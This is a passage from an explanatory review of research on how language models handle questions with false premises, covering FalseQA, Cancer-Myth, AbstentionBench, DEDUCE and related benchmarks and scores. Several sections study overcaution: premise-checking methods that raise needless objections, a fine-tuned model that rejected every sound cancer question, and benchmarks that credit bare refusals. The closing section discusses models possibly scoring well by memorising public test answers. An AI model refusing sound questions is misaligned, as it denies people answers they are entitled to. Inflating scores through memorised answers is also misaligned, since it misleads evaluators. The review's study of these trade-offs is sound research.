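To estimate the effect in ordinary use, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% had false premises. They weighted the grades to match:

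expected score = 0.13 × average grade on false-premise questions + 0.87 × average grade on sound questions

For Gemini on Cancer-Myth without outside documents, this gives about 4.6 for plain prompting and 1.7 for checking the premise first. The 13% comes from a small sample, and Wang and colleagues note that the share may be higher in medicine. But false-premise questions would have to make up about 60% of the total for checking first to do better than plain prompting.

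The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, although endorsing a patient's false belief about cancer could do more harm than questioning a true one. The grades for sound questions also don't measure whether the answers were correct. The study therefore shows that these methods cause unnecessary objections, which is narrower than the title's claim that they degrade "General QA Performance".

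If 13% of questions again had false premises, the final MACAW model would catch about 111 of the 130 false premises in 1,000 questions. If it wrongly flagged 12% of the other questions, as it did on FalseQA, it would make about 106 mistaken objections, nearly as many as its correct ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1.4%, as it did on ARC-DA, it would make about 12.

Wang and colleagues gave models the premises as separate statements and traced the problem to fact-checking. Without outside documents, Gemini rejected 93% of the false premises about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler facts from Wikidata, a public database, it accepted 74% of the true statements, while the open models accepted 9% to 26%. Many models tended to call a statement false whether or not it was, and Hu and colleagues could not rule this out in their pilot.

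The study also applied the FalseQA training method to Qwen2.5-7B. On Cancer-Myth, the trained model rejected every sound question about cancer. But the training data combined false-premise questions about cancer with sound questions from ARC-DA, because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its own sound questions. The model could therefore separate the two kinds by topic alone, which is the kind of shortcut that FalseQA's matched pairs were meant to prevent.

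CREPE provided a better test because its training data includes both false-premise and sound questions. Without outside documents, the share with the top grade fell from 20% to 13% for false-premise questions and from 97% to 92% for sound ones. Checking CREPE's premises often requires knowledge that a model of this size lacks, and training it to object did not supply that knowledge.

None of the methods removed the trade-off between rebutting false premises and answering sound questions, but two changes reduced it for Gemini. Wang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. When they optimised the prompt only on false-premise questions about cancer, Gemini got the top grade on 97% of those questions but on 21% of sound ones. With web search, the figures were 91% and 62%. Optimising the prompt on both kinds of question, without web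 search, gave 50% and 96%. When 13% of questions have false premises, this prompt scores about the same as plain prompting.

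## How do later models handle false premises?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT by the time Hu and colleagues published their paper. They wrote that ChatGPT already handled false-premise questions well, but they could not inspect the model to find out why.

Later papers disagree about whether FalseQA is still difficult. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *MultiHoax*, write that recent language models easily handle such simple questions, such as the one about the color of human wings, but they give no scores for this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, tested five models released after FalseQA and found many failures. Accuracy was 37.0% for Google's Gemma3-12B, 43.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 51.6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, scored 65.2% and 69.5%.

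### Why the scores are so low

Part of the disagreement may be about which models count as recent. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and three of them are small enough to run on a single graphics card. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, did best. But size and age don't explain everything, because Gemma3-12B, the largest and newest of the three small models, did worst.

The strict scoring rule might also have lowered the models' scores, but it is not the main reason they were low, because the models often failed to object to false premises. The rule counted a reply as accurate only if it contained the reference answer, so it could miss valid rebuttals that were worded differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues also had another model, o3-mini, grade each reply from 1 to 5. A reply that accepted or ignored the false premise got a 1 or 2, and one that identified most of the errors got a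 4 or 5. Gemma3-12B got a 1 or 2 on 63.8% of the false-premise questions, Llama on 54.8% and Qwen on 44.2%. On a sample of 100 replies, o3-mini's grades agreed closely with human grades.

Another possible reason is that the replies were very short. On FalseQA, GPT-4o-mini's default replies averaged 14.6 tokens and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 10.4. Chatbots usually write more than that, so the test prompt may have encouraged brief answers. One default reply to "Name a seafood that come from desert" was "Caviar". A prompt that encourages answers of a word or two may make a model less likely to object, although FalseQA's explanations average only 12 tokens.

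The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, reran Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench on Llama-3.1-8B with a much higher limit of 4,000 tokens per reply. Llama caught 52.6% of FalseQA's false premises. The run used at most 100 FalseQA questions, including some without false premises, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Even with plenty of space to object, this small model missed about half of the false premises. Shafiei and colleagues' remark therefore does not hold for models of this size, though it may be right about the largest chatbots.

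### Examples, reasoning and checking

Wang, Sun and colleagues compared several ways of improving the scores. They gave the models worked examples, told them to reason step by step, or fine-tuned them in the conventional way. They also tested their own method, DEDUCE, which has three stages:

1. **Detect.** The model splits the question into small factual claims, checks whether each is true and whether any two conflict, and summarises the errors.
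2. **Devise.** The model drafts a plan for the reply and then criticises the plan in the role of a reviewer. If the reviewer finds faults, the model takes a third role, the arbiter, and writes a final plan.
3. **Correct.** The model follows the plan, which means pointing out the error, giving the correct facts and answering whatever can still be answered.

DEDUCE can run as a series of prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned models on good examples of its output so that they could respond without all the intermediate prompts. The table gives accuracy on FalseQA:

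| Model | Default | Worked examples | Step by step | Conventional fine-tuning | DEDUCE, prompts | DEDUCE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% | 70.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 57.2% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 69.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 37.0% | 42.9% | 41.3% | 53.6% | 73.3% | 79.6% |

Worked examples helped every model, as they had helped GPT-3 in 2023, but the gain for Qwen was tiny. They raised GPT-4o-mini to 74.6% and DeepSeek-V3 to 79.1%. GPT-4o-mini's replies grew by fewer than three tokens on average, which is more evidence that a model can object briefly when examples show that objecting is acceptable.

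Step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on FalseQA from 43.8% to 31.1%. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that misses an error at the start reasons from it and ends up further from the truth. This is plausible for Llama on FalseQA, but it isn't a general rule. Reasoning changed the other four models' scores by less than five points, and three of them improved slightly. On MisFactQA, a harder dataset that the researchers built, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 30.2% to 46.5%.

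DEDUCE produced the largest gains, but some of its most elaborate parts may be unnecessary. Removing the error summary from Llama's prompts lowered accuracy by only about one point, from 69.0% to 67.9%. Removing the planning stage lowered accuracy by eight points. For GPT-4o-mini, an earlier method that checks a question's assumptions without debate reached 82.8%, almost as high as DEDUCE's 83.9%. The earlier method used a stronger model, GPT-4o, for the checking, which may explain some of its success.

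The results also don't show how often DEDUCE rejects sound questions. The researchers tested on all 687 of FalseQA's false-premise test questions but only 213 of the sound ones, and their main results don't separate the two. If accuracy covers both kinds, a model that correctly rebutted every false premise but also rejected every sound question would score 76%, about what the fine-tuned models scored. Those models probably didn't reject every sound question, since they still missed about a fifth of the false premises, but the original balanced test set would have made these mistaken rejections much easier to detect.

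### FalseQA inside AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues reuse FalseQA to study a broader skill they call "abstention", which means avoiding a direct answer to a question, whether because the answer is unknown, the question is vague or the premise is false. They label FalseQA's false-premise questions "should abstain", along with questions about the future and medical questions with the patient's details removed.

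In AbstentionBench, a reply to a false-premise question counts as an abstention if it points out the mistake, even if it goes on to answer a corrected version. A bare "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" also counts. Hu and colleagues had required a rebuttal to explain the error, but a model could do well on FalseQA in AbstentionBench without ever doing so.

Llama-3.1-8B judges the replies. Its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time, though it missed 17% of the abstentions that people identified. The judge's prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning to rely mostly on the question and answers. This could bias the judge towards the expected verdict.

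In the best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models correctly abstained less often than the ordinary models they were built from. Averaged across the datasets, the share of questions on which the models correctly abstained fell from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and from 71% to 43% for s1.1, an average drop of 24 percentage points. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate on answerable questions. They often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer, as did the models in Liu and colleagues' study of unsolvable mathematics.

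Two pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning training always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained correctly 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The 24-point figure covers every kind of question in the benchmark, so the figure for false premises alone could be different. The researchers suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to always answer. If so, including unanswerable questions in that training should help.

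Model size made little difference in AbstentionBench. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained correctly 66%, 64% and 68% of the time. These figures are averages across datasets, so the larger models could still have done better on FalseQA, but Kirichenko and colleagues show the results for individual datasets only in charts. A Stanford University database republishes their scores for 23 models, but identifies the models by codes and displays no separate score for FalseQA.

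### Premises that are harder to catch

Someone who knows that people have no wings can immediately reject a question about the color of human wings, but the questions in MultiHoax require at least two steps. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model must work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio and then recall that Iran's only freestyle gold there came in the 74 kg class.

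The dataset has 700 such questions about seven countries. Each offers three plausible names or facts and the option "I do not know", which is always correct. Shafiei and colleagues found that all six models they tested struggled. But a correct answer doesn't show whether a model spotted the error or just didn't know, and a model that always chose "I do not know" would get full marks.

MisFactQA shows that how well models handle false premises depends heavily on the size of the error. One question asks why David Trimble received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999, though he received it in 1998. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested models on 199 sampled items, each with a correct version and several false ones. Gemma3-12B answered 59.5% of the correct versions accurately but 0% of those with a single false premise. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 6.2%. Warning the models that the question might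 contain errors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on false premises from 11.6% to 43.0%, but Gemma3-12B's rose only to 1.0%.

These scores are low partly because the expectations are strict. A reply that explained Trimble's role in the Northern Ireland peace process would be useful even if it overlooked the wrong year, but an answer to a question about human wings can't be useful if it overlooks the false premise.

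Newer models also miss subtle false premises. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to abstain and compares one of them with three commercial models on AbstentionBench. Its false-premise results come from (QA)², a dataset of questions with questionable assumptions, rather than FalseQA. Gemini 3 caught 66.7% of the false premises, GPT-5.2 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.6%.

The percentages fit a sample of 54 false-premise questions and 46 sound ones. If that was the sample, Gemini 3 caught 36 false premises and wrongly abstained on 5 sound questions, GPT-5.2 caught 32 and wrongly abstained on 11, and Sonnet 4.5 caught 30 and wrongly abstained on 6. The sample is too small to rank these three models reliably. The trained model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, caught 28 false premises and wrongly abstained on only 3 sound questions, but it answered far fewer of the sound questions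 correctly than the others did.

Some of the misses may be due to the dataset. Shafiei and colleagues note that some premises in (QA)² can become true over time, such as the assumption that a television season has yet to arrive on a streaming service. FalseQA rarely has this problem because most of its false premises, such as tigers laying eggs, contradict facts that don't change.

Anthropic runs its own false-premise test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The chart in the system card labels this a "dishonesty rate", apparently by mistake. All three models took the same version of the test, but Anthropic had made it harder, so their scores cannot be compared with those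 in earlier system cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. The scores also do not measure how often the models object to true premises.

Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview's 80% is therefore not an upper limit for current models.

### What a FalseQA score means now

FalseQA remains useful for small models, whose default scores have plenty of room to improve. Researchers can use it to test whether a model objects to an obvious absurdity without a reminder, and whether a new prompt or training method makes it object more often. If they include all of the dataset's sound questions, they can also measure how many false alarms the change causes. A high score is much weaker evidence of how a model would handle a wrong date, a mistaken medical belief or an error that takes two steps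 to find.

High scores are also harder to interpret because the questions and their explanations have been public since 2023. Developers train models on text from the web, so a newer model may have been trained on the exact reference answers. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same warning about all of AbstentionBench, which uses only public data. They found that the training data for the Tülu models includes part of CoCoNot, another of its datasets.

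Seeing the test questions during training would normally raise a model's score, so the failures of Gemma, Llama and Qwen are still informative. A near-perfect score from a current model would need to be checked with new questions. A few hundred pairs, kept private, would be enough to show whether the model had learned to check premises or had memorised the answers.
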